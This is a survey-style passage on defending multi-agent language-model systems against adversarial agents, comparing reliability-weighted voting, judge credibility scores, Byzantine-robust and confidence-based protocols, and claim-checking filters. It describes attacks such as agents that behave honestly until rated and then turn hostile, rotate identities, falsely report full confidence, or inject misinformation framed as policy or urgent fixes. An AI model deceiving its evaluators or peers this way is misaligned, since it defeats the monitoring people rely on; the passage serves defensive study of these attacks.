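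An adversary can also change how it chooses wrong answers. Stan and Napoletano trained the error-rate version on adversaries that chose wrong answers in one way and tested it on adversaries that chose them in another. Its accuracy on PubMedQA and MMLU was 53 to 58%, compared with 84% on PubMedQA when the pattern stayed the same. Single ratings had a lower best accuracy but were more robust, because they record only how often an agent is right.

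The debate weakened the defence. On claims with two adversaries, BDA with one rating per agent was right 93% of the time when it used only the agents' first proposals, compared with 74% after the full debate. During the discussion, adversaries won over some of the honest agents whose votes the method relied on. Most of the protection therefore comes from the classical weighted vote, which needs no discussion.

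### When a record stops being informative

In the example with options A and B, the group chooses A only because the two unreliable agents also did badly on the labelled questions. If they had answered those questions honestly and earned ratings of 0.65 too, each vote for B would divide the odds on A by 1.86 instead of multiplying them by 4. The odds would be 1.86 / (1.86 × 1.86) = 0.54, a probability of 0.35 for A, and the group would choose B, as the majority did.

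Stan and Napoletano tested this case with two adversaries that behaved well until the labelled questions were over. BDA was right 17% of the time, compared with 37% for the majority vote, because it relied on the adversaries' earlier record. Its accuracy rose to 45% when the adversaries had already turned hostile on a fifth of the labelled questions, and to 72% when they had been hostile on all of them. Re-rating agents frequently therefore limits how long such an agent can benefit from its earlier record. Comparing an agent's error rates between two batches of labelled questions can also reveal the change. In the tests, a change that affected a fifth of the newer batch was clearly distinguishable from chance variation, but one that affected a tenth was not.

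A record is also useful only if each agent keeps the same identity. If the two adversaries could return under new names, they would start with a newcomer's rating instead of 0.20. They could also hide by taking turns giving wrong answers. In another simulation, two of the three agents, chosen afresh for each question, gave wrong answers. All three agents built up similar records, so BDA with single ratings treated them all as average and was right only 30% of the time. The error-rate version was right 81% of the time because every agent was usually wrong according to its tables, so it reversed all their answers. When the chosen agents were wrong in only 40% of their moves, neither version beat the majority vote.

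The method uses labelled questions to decide which side of a disagreement to trust, and these need to resemble later questions. Ratings from two sets of claims improved calibration on a third set in all three combinations, and accuracy in two. When Stan and Napoletano applied the ratings to PubMedQA, the accuracy advantage disappeared. An agent's reliability may differ between subjects.

### Other evidence of reliability

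Designers who lack labelled questions have looked for other evidence of which agents are reliable. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh use a judge's feedback (*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, 2025). Zheng, Chen and colleagues use each agent's confidence in its own answer (*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, 2025). Lee, Yun and colleagues have each agent score the messages it receives (*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, 2026). Wu, Song and colleagues train a controller to set which agents read one another, based on how similar their answers are (*Group Perspective Matters*, 2026).

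| Design | What it observes | Whom the group must trust | Bad agents in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stan and Napoletano | Moves on labelled and new questions | Whoever supplies the labels | Up to 2 of 3 |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Marks for the team's answer and each agent's contribution | The judge | 1 to 4 of 5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Confidence, stated or read from inside the model | The agents, or whoever reads their internal states | 6 of 7, but weaker models instead of liars |
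| Lee and colleagues | The reader's own score for each message | The reader's judgement | Up to 3 of 7 |
| Wu and colleagues | Similarity between agents' answers | The trained controller | None |

### Credibility scores from a judge

In the design by Ebrahimi and colleagues, every agent starts with a credibility score of 0.5. After each question, a judge model gives the team's answer a reward r between −1 (misleading) and 1 (correct). Each agent's score then changes in proportion to its contribution k:

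new score = old score × (1 + η · k · r),

where η sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.5, for example, an agent with a score of 0.5 that contributed 0.6 to a correct answer would rise to 0.65. The same contribution to a completely wrong answer would lower it to 0.35. An adversary that persuades the team therefore loses more credibility than a bystander does.

When the agents don't communicate, the software can measure their contributions with Shapley values. It adds their answers to the pool one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each agent's answer changes the reward. When the agents do communicate, removing one would also change what the others write, so the judge reads the discussion and estimates the contributions. A coordinator model then receives the scores with the answers and decides. Unlike a BDA weight, a credibility score can't become negative, so a known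 adversary loses its influence, but its answers never count as evidence for the opposite.

The main tests used teams of two honest agents and three adversaries, all running on the same small open-weight model, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. On school maths problems, a Qwen2.5-7B team with random links between agents reached 75.5% accuracy, 10.5 points more than with the same coordinator without the scores. Across the other models, tasks and networks, the effect ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 51. On maths and statistics exam questions, accuracy stayed near 31% whether the team of five had one adversary or four, while a coordinator without scores never exceeded 24%.

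A majority vote still did better than credibility scores on the school maths problems. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to mistakes by the judge, which had difficulty assessing contributions to a chain of mathematical reasoning. The vote also benefited because adversaries still sometimes gave the correct answer. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the Qwen team's accuracy on these problems fell by 54%. A stronger judge might solve this, but Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it might then be simpler to give the judge the original question.

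### Byzantine faults and stated confidence

A Byzantine fault is a failure in which part of a system may do anything, including sending different messages to different recipients. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. With unsigned messages, participants can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of them are faulty, so a group of seven can tolerate two. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the answer is true, so if all the honest participants start with the same wrong answer, a protocol that works perfectly will preserve it.

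Agents that can assess an answer's content might cope with more faults, and Zheng and colleagues report success with six bad agents out of seven. In their protocol, an agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence among its supporters, however few they are. An agent's confidence is either a number between 0 and 1 that it gives when asked, or the output of a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right.

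With the probe, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14% to 100% when all seven could communicate, both on school maths and on questions about safe responses. With stated confidence, it rose from 70% to 90% on maths but only from 26% to 30% on the safety questions.

The six "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that answered as well as they could, so these results don't show that a group can withstand six liars. Each test used ten questions chosen because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one did not. Even so, the weaker agents' first answers on the maths questions must have been right at least 65% of the time, because 70% of all first answers were correct. These agents also had no reason to misstate their confidence. The probe doesn't rely on stated confidence, but it requires access to every model's internal states, and an outside participant could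 refuse that access or fake the states.

Lee and colleagues tested the obvious attack, in which an adversary always reports a confidence of 1.0. They compared the confidence-based protocol with their own protocol in groups of seven agents that could all read one another. The table shows the accuracy of the strongest honest agents before and after the exchange.

| Test | Bad agents | Stated confidence | Reader's own scores |
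|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems, GPT-4o mini | 1 adversary, 2 weaker models | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions, GPT-5 | 1 adversary, 2 weaker models | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| HMMT competition maths, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 adversaries | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

One agent that lied about its confidence was enough to ruin the performance of a group that included four copies of GPT-5. Confidence can be useful evidence among honest agents, but an adversary can easily report any level of confidence.

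### Letting the reader keep score

In Lee and colleagues' protocol, each agent uses its own model to score its own answer and the messages it receives, ignoring any confidence the senders state. It then discards up to F messages that score below its own answer, starting with the lowest, and revises its answer using the rest. The designer sets F to the largest number of bad neighbours that any agent might have, which was three in these tests. The agents repeat the exchange for six rounds. A group of seven needs 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for a simple vote.

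Discarding messages could split a sparse network into groups that no longer influence one another. Lee and colleagues therefore require that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside it. Under this condition, every agent keeps at least one message, and some agent can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. The remaining messages may still be wrong, because the filter depends on the reader's scores. An overconfident agent may discard correct answers, and copies of one model that share a misconception may all score the wrong answer highly. Honest readers can also score the same message differently, and these differences in trust can polarise a group.

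The evidence mainly shows that the filter limits harm. In the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, all four honest agents had every answer right before the exchange, so a majority vote would already have scored 100% and the exchange could only make them worse. Weaker honest agents did improve in other tests, for instance from 26% to 34% on the 100 maths problems. However, the adversaries only sent stored answers from a weaker model and did not try to write arguments that would appeal to the reader. A flawed rationale written for the specific question would be a harder test.

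Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, assign scoring to a separate group of evaluators. Each evaluator marks every answer on five criteria, and the software combines the marks with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' marks. For a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 80, 84 and 88 and two dishonest ones give it 0, the average is about 50, but the median is 80.

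The median protects a group only while most evaluators are honest. In one example, eight honest evaluators kept a bad answer from winning when there were up to six dishonest evaluators, but not when there were seven. The bad answer was easy to recognise because it contained advertising. Honest evaluators were less reliable at judging answers with ordinary mistakes, and in one case they gave a wrong answer a combined score of 83 and a correct one 56.

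### Choosing which agents read one another

Wu and colleagues don't rate individual answers at all. Their software measures how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages the two figures. It then applies subjective logic, a form of probability that keeps a separate share for uncertainty. For agent i in a group of V agents, the belief in peer j and the remaining uncertainty are

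b_ij = e_ij / (E_i + V) and u_i = V / (E_i + V),

where e_ij is the similarity between the two agents and E_i is the sum of agent i's similarities to all its peers. In a group of three, an agent with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to its peers has beliefs of 0.20 and 0.13 and an uncertainty of 0.67. The uncertainty can't fall below 0.6 in such a group, even if all three responses are identical. It therefore measures how much the agents differ, and not how likely they are to be wrong.

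A controller trained by trial and error receives these numbers and each agent's identity, and decides which peers each agent will read in the next round. A second controller adjusts how random each agent's word choices are. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on four sets of maths problems was 72.3% with the controllers, 65.3% in ordinary debate and 65.2% by majority vote. Debate with the controllers used a third as many tokens as ordinary debate. On three harder sets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% with the controllers and 49.3% in ordinary debate. Removing the controller that selects peers reduced accuracy more than removing any other part, which suggests that reading fewer peers is often better than reading all of them.

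The main experiments include no dishonest agents, so they don't show what share of adversaries the design could tolerate. Similarity alone can't distinguish a shared truth from a shared mistake, and an adversary could imitate its peers' reasoning while changing the step that matters. Any ability to favour correct answers has to come from training, which rewards the controllers when the final answer matches an answer key, so this design too needs labelled questions.

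## Checking claims instead of trusting speakers

Suppose Agent A has been right 90% of the time and Agent B 60% of the time. When they disagree about the van, weighting their votes by reliability gives Agent A's answer, 45 km/h. One multiplication shows that this is wrong, because a van averaging 45 km/h over the three-hour trip would cover 135 kilometres, not 120.

Verification means testing a claim in a way that doesn't depend on the agent that made it. It can reject a reliable agent's mistake and accept an unreliable agent's correct point, whereas a reliability rating applies equally to everything an agent says. It also works on agents that have no track record or that behaved well only until they had earned a good rating. But someone has to find a test that the claim would probably fail if it were false.

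### Four kinds of check

| Check | In the van example | How it can repeat the error |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | Add the two travel times and divide 120 by the total | The checker averages the two speeds again |
| Running code or a formal proof | Have a program simulate the trip minute by minute | The program's author assumed that the speeds count equally |
| Source lookup | Find the logged departure and arrival times | The source copied its figure from the agents' own report |
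| Review by another model | Ask a model outside the debate to look for a faulty step | The reviewer finds the same argument convincing |

Recalculation is independent of the original error only if the checker uses a different method. Redoing Agent A's sum confirms that the average of 30 and 60 is 45, but the arithmetic was not in dispute. Running code removes arithmetic slips and shows what a program does, but an agent that writes its misconception into the test will still get the wrong answer. Similarly, a formal proof, in which a computer checks every logical step, guarantees that the conclusion follows from the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the question.

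A source is independent if its content doesn't derive from the claim being tested. Review by another model is often the least independent of the four sources, especially if the reviewer is a copy of the debaters and reads their reasoning before forming its own view.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a reviewer's independence from the debaters matters. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being true, and an independent reviewer passes 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If the claim passes, its odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.95 / 0.10 = 14.25, a probability of 93%. Now suppose the reviewer tends to make the same mistake as the debaters, and so passes 80% of their false claims while still passing 95% of true ones. The same verdict then raises the odds only to 1.5 × 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.78, a probability of 64%.

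### Shared assumptions in coding debates

Debate is itself a form of review by other models, and programming shows where it falls short. In *Enhancing LLM Performance Through Debate*, Chun, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three agents debate four kinds of coding task while a fourth agent acted as judge. The agents had to predict a program's input from its output, predict its output from its input, translate code between Java and Python, and summarise code, all without running the programs.

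In 786 debates, covering about 17% of the problems, the judge found no acceptable answer. The researchers sorted these failures by how the agents' positions had changed:

| Pattern | Failed debates | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, then forced agreement | 102 | A false assumption that the agents shared (50) |
| Agreement, then divergence | 465 | Agents found different faults in the same answer (159) |
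| Disagreement throughout | 219 | Agents kept repeating their first answers (77) |

Shared assumptions, such as which environment the code would run in or which libraries it would import, led to 49% of the forced agreements. Agents that share an assumption have little reason to question it, so they may never bring it up in further rounds. Running the code could expose a missing import at once. Peer pressure, in which an agent dropped a correct answer because the majority disagreed, caused another 25 of these failures.

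The 49% figure describes only one pattern, and the 50 debates make up just 6% of the failures. In 65 of the debates that never reached agreement, the agents held different false assumptions and spent the discussion arguing about them. False premises therefore explain at least 115 of the 786 failures, or about 15%.

The count also leaves out debates in which the judge accepted a wrong answer, and there must have been many. On output prediction, the judge rejected all the answers for 14% of the problems, but the automated tests Chun and colleagues used for scoring imply that 57% of the final answers were wrong with DeepSeek-Coder and 64% with GPT-4o. The judge, which only read the arguments, missed most of the errors that a test could catch.

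Chun and colleagues call for explicit validation of intermediate answers, but the remedy they tested was to make better use of the judge, which could declare that nobody had won, explain what was wrong and restart the debate. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 28% to 93% on one set of output questions, but accuracy fell from 50% to 48% on another. The study therefore gives a good reason to run code during a debate, but it doesn't show how much that would help.

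### Tools and reviewers compared

Giving an agent a tool to check its work is not enough if the agent also decides what to test. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) examined this in data cleaning, where an agent writes steps to correct a messy table. A single agent that could run code to check its own work scored 1.3 points lower than one that couldn't, but the difference was indistinguishable from chance over 78 paired cases. Debate with a separate critic that ran code improved the results.

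A review helps only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. According to *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, an agent is about as accurate at checking its own work as it was at producing it, so its corrections and new errors roughly cancel out. A critic told to find faults questions claims that the author would take for granted. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one type of task.

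Other recent designs give agents different evidence or different duties. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), a debate system for checking facts, the agents use different search tools, which should make it less likely that one misleading page reaches them all. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has a verifier challenge weak or unsupported parts of an argument during the dialogue and then give a verdict. The earlier challenge avoids one weakness of the late verifier that Becker and colleagues tested in debates, which commented only after the agents had stated their answers and never raised accuracy.

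*Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) assigns an advocate, a sceptic and an arbitrator to review research. They identified 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% in standard debate, and needed 2.4 times fewer model calls. Identifying more contested claims is useful if a person or a tool then checks them, since a contested claim may be true. The method also misses any false claim that all three roles accept.

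Reviewers can also approve a conclusion without examining the reason for it. Becker and colleagues describe a 2026 test by Trivedi in digital forensics, where models read an examiner's interpretation of the times at which files were last opened. The interpretation depended on the unsupported premise that Windows 10 stops updating those times by default. Most of the models confirmed the interpretation without objecting, although they knew enough to object. If a reviewer had been asked "Does Windows 10 do this by default?", it would have had to address the premise and could have looked up the answer.

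### ARGUS and correction in transit

A system can check messages between agents before the recipients rely on them. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARGUS, which does this without additional training. A language model goes through a message sentence by sentence, taking the task's goal into account, and compares the claims with knowledge from its own training. If it finds a false claim, it corrects the message.

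To test ARGUS, the researchers built MisinfoTask, a collection of complex, realistic tasks into which an attacker injects misinformation. Across several kinds of attack, ARGUS reduced "misinformation toxicity", their measure of the planted claims' effect, by about 28% on average, though most of the measured toxicity remained. It also raised the task success rate under attack by about 10%.

ARGUS makes use of knowledge that agents often have but fail to apply. Kawada and Kellis found that models would correctly reject a candidate answer and then use it anyway, so it may help to make the check a separate step and to change the message itself. But a check against the model's memory can catch a false statement about geography, not establish where a company stores its data or when a particular van left the depot. If the checking model shares the debaters' misconception, it will miss the mistake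 and could even "correct" a true statement.

In the experiments, ARGUS monitored every channel but one, so the results give little evidence about how well it would work in a large network where it could monitor only a few. Li, Mi and colleagues acknowledge that the checks add computation but don't measure how much.

### Tracing claims through messages

Xie and colleagues, whose cascade model appeared earlier, propose a filter that compares each new claim with a record of earlier ones. The filter sits between the agents and intercepts every outgoing message. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into small claims that can each be true or false, and a smaller model compares each one with the claims already confirmed:

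| Label | Relation to the confirmed claims | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | They imply the new claim | Passes it on and records it as confirmed |
| Red | They contradict it | Blocks the message and returns it with the conflicting evidence |
| Yellow | They neither imply nor contradict it | Checks it, or passes it on marked as uncertain |

Suppose the scheduling agent writes that the van averages 45 km/h and that three round trips take eight hours. The filter treats these as two claims. If the record already contains a confirmed travel time of three hours per round trip, the second claim contradicts it, because three trips would take nine hours. The filter returns the message to the agent for rewriting. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the contradicted claim and lets the rest through, so that one disputed sentence can't halt the work.

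Designers choose how many yellow claims to check. The fast mode checks none, the balanced mode checks those from the most influential agents, such as the ones that summarise or make final decisions, and the strict mode checks them all. Each check searches a knowledge base that the researchers built and then gets a verdict from GPT-4o-mini. The record also stores each claim's source, time and relation to other claims, so an auditor can trace where an error entered.

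Xie and colleagues tested the filter on three of the six frameworks from their earlier experiments, with planted claims presented plainly, as company policy, or as an urgent security fix. They compared it with agents that reviewed their own messages, with AGrail, which accepts or rejects whole messages, and with a control-flow guard, which restricts the routes by which agents can pass work to each other.

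| Defence | Final product free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |
| Claim filter, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Claim filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Claim filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

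AGrail and the control-flow guard mostly kept false claims out by preventing the team from finishing its work. The claim filter could remove one sentence and keep the rest, which explains much of its advantage. Self-review did worst when the false claim seemed to have authority behind it, with only 1 to 19% of final products free of it. In those cases the agent was checking its message with the same beliefs that had produced it.

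Detecting false claims without blocking them was almost useless. Removing the strict version's ability to block them left only 3% of the final products clean, compared with 2% with no defence. Removing the step that splits messages into claims left 40% clean, though the result varied widely between runs.

The fast mode did nearly as well as the strict one without looking anything up. In that mode, a claim can be confirmed only if earlier confirmed claims imply it. Either the record started with facts that contradicted the planted claims, or the uncertainty labels were enough to make agents cautious. If the record held such facts, the filter would probably do worse on a new subject, where nobody has confirmed anything yet.

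The filter was also weaker in one framework, LangGraph. When the false claim was presented there as an urgent security fix, all three modes kept 77% of the final products clean, so the extra checks did not help. Xie and colleagues tested only attacks that followed fixed scripts, not an attacker that adapts to the filter. Such an attacker might try to get one false claim confirmed, because the filter would then block true claims that contradict it.

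### A proposal for auditable belief updates

In *Auditable Belief Updates*, Li, Wang and colleagues propose recording changes in each agent's beliefs along with the messages it sends. They define a belief as a commitment that an agent stores and acts on. The record would include each belief's strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source and its vulnerability to manipulation. An auditor could then see that Agent B moved from 40 to 45, and that its only new evidence was Agent A's argument.

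A component called the Cognitive Firewall would block a large change that has little evidence behind it and depends mainly on a vulnerability, such as an appeal to the user's self-image. This suits emotional manipulation better than the van example. Agent A's argument is calm and detailed, so the firewall would stop it only if something identified the reasoning as bad evidence.

The proposal also limits the influence of agreement. An agent's new belief would be

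b_new = O(b, S) + γ · λ · ∇ log P(b),

where O(b, S) is the update that the agent would make from the message S alone. The second term pulls the belief towards the group's view, P, with strength λ. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how independent the sources are, how much evidence supports the agreement, how likely it is that the agents coordinated, and how varied the agreeing groups are. If five agents repeat one report, γ should be close to 0, so their agreement would add little. Li, Wang and colleagues name these four inputs without giving a formula for combining them.

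The evidence so far does not include a test of this mechanism in a debate. Some of it comes from simulations in which the researchers assumed how beliefs change with and without the safeguards, so the results largely reflect those assumptions. The rest comes from a small prototype. On 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, the prototype reduced unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2%, as judged by GPT-4o mini, and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless cases. On 400 attacks on agents' tools and memory, it reduced how often the agent chose the attacker's tool from 6.5% to zero and blocked no safe tools. These results suggest that the records can support a useful filter, but they do not yet show that the records can stop a group from agreeing on a persuasive error.

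### When checks fail or cost too much

Some answers cannot be checked. In Wang's audit experiment, the reserve had no correct figure, and calculation cannot settle most moral dilemmas. A checker can still test the factual premises, such as whether a document supports management's explanation, but agents that agree on every fact may reach different judgements. For private or very recent matters, an answer may exist that the checker cannot obtain. The system must then either block the claim and risk losing something true, or pass it on with a warning and rely on readers to heed it.

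Lookups can also double-count evidence, because a checker that counts pages will confirm a false report that several websites have copied. The record that Xie and colleagues propose can show that two messages inside the system came from the same claim, but it can't show that two outside websites did. The checker therefore needs to trace the report to an original document or test it another way.

False alarms become a serious problem when most claims are true. Suppose agents exchange 10,000 claims, 100 of them false, and a checker catches 90% of the false ones while wrongly blocking 1% of the true ones. It blocks 90 false claims and 99 true ones, so more than half of the claims it blocks are true. Returning a blocked claim to the agent that made it, along with the conflicting evidence, does less damage than deleting it, because the agent can then defend the claim.

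Checks also take time. If a filter holds every message until it has been checked, the whole team waits. If it checks in the background, other agents may build on a false claim before the filter flags it. Checking only influential agents is a reasonable compromise in the tests by Xie and colleagues. The strict mode used 87% more tokens than the balanced one and kept one more final product in a hundred clean. The best choice depends on the claim, since checking the van's speed takes one multiplication, while checking a long program or a scientific result may take more work than producing it.

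A checker's verdict can also be a persuasive error. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, tested a debate system that retrieves evidence and explains to people why a claim is true or false. Its explanations were about as persuasive as those of human experts when its verdict was right, but they could strengthen people's misconceptions when it was wrong, even alongside an accurate explanation by a human. An agent that receives a checker's verdict needs access to the calculation, program output or source behind it, so that it can check the verdict itself.
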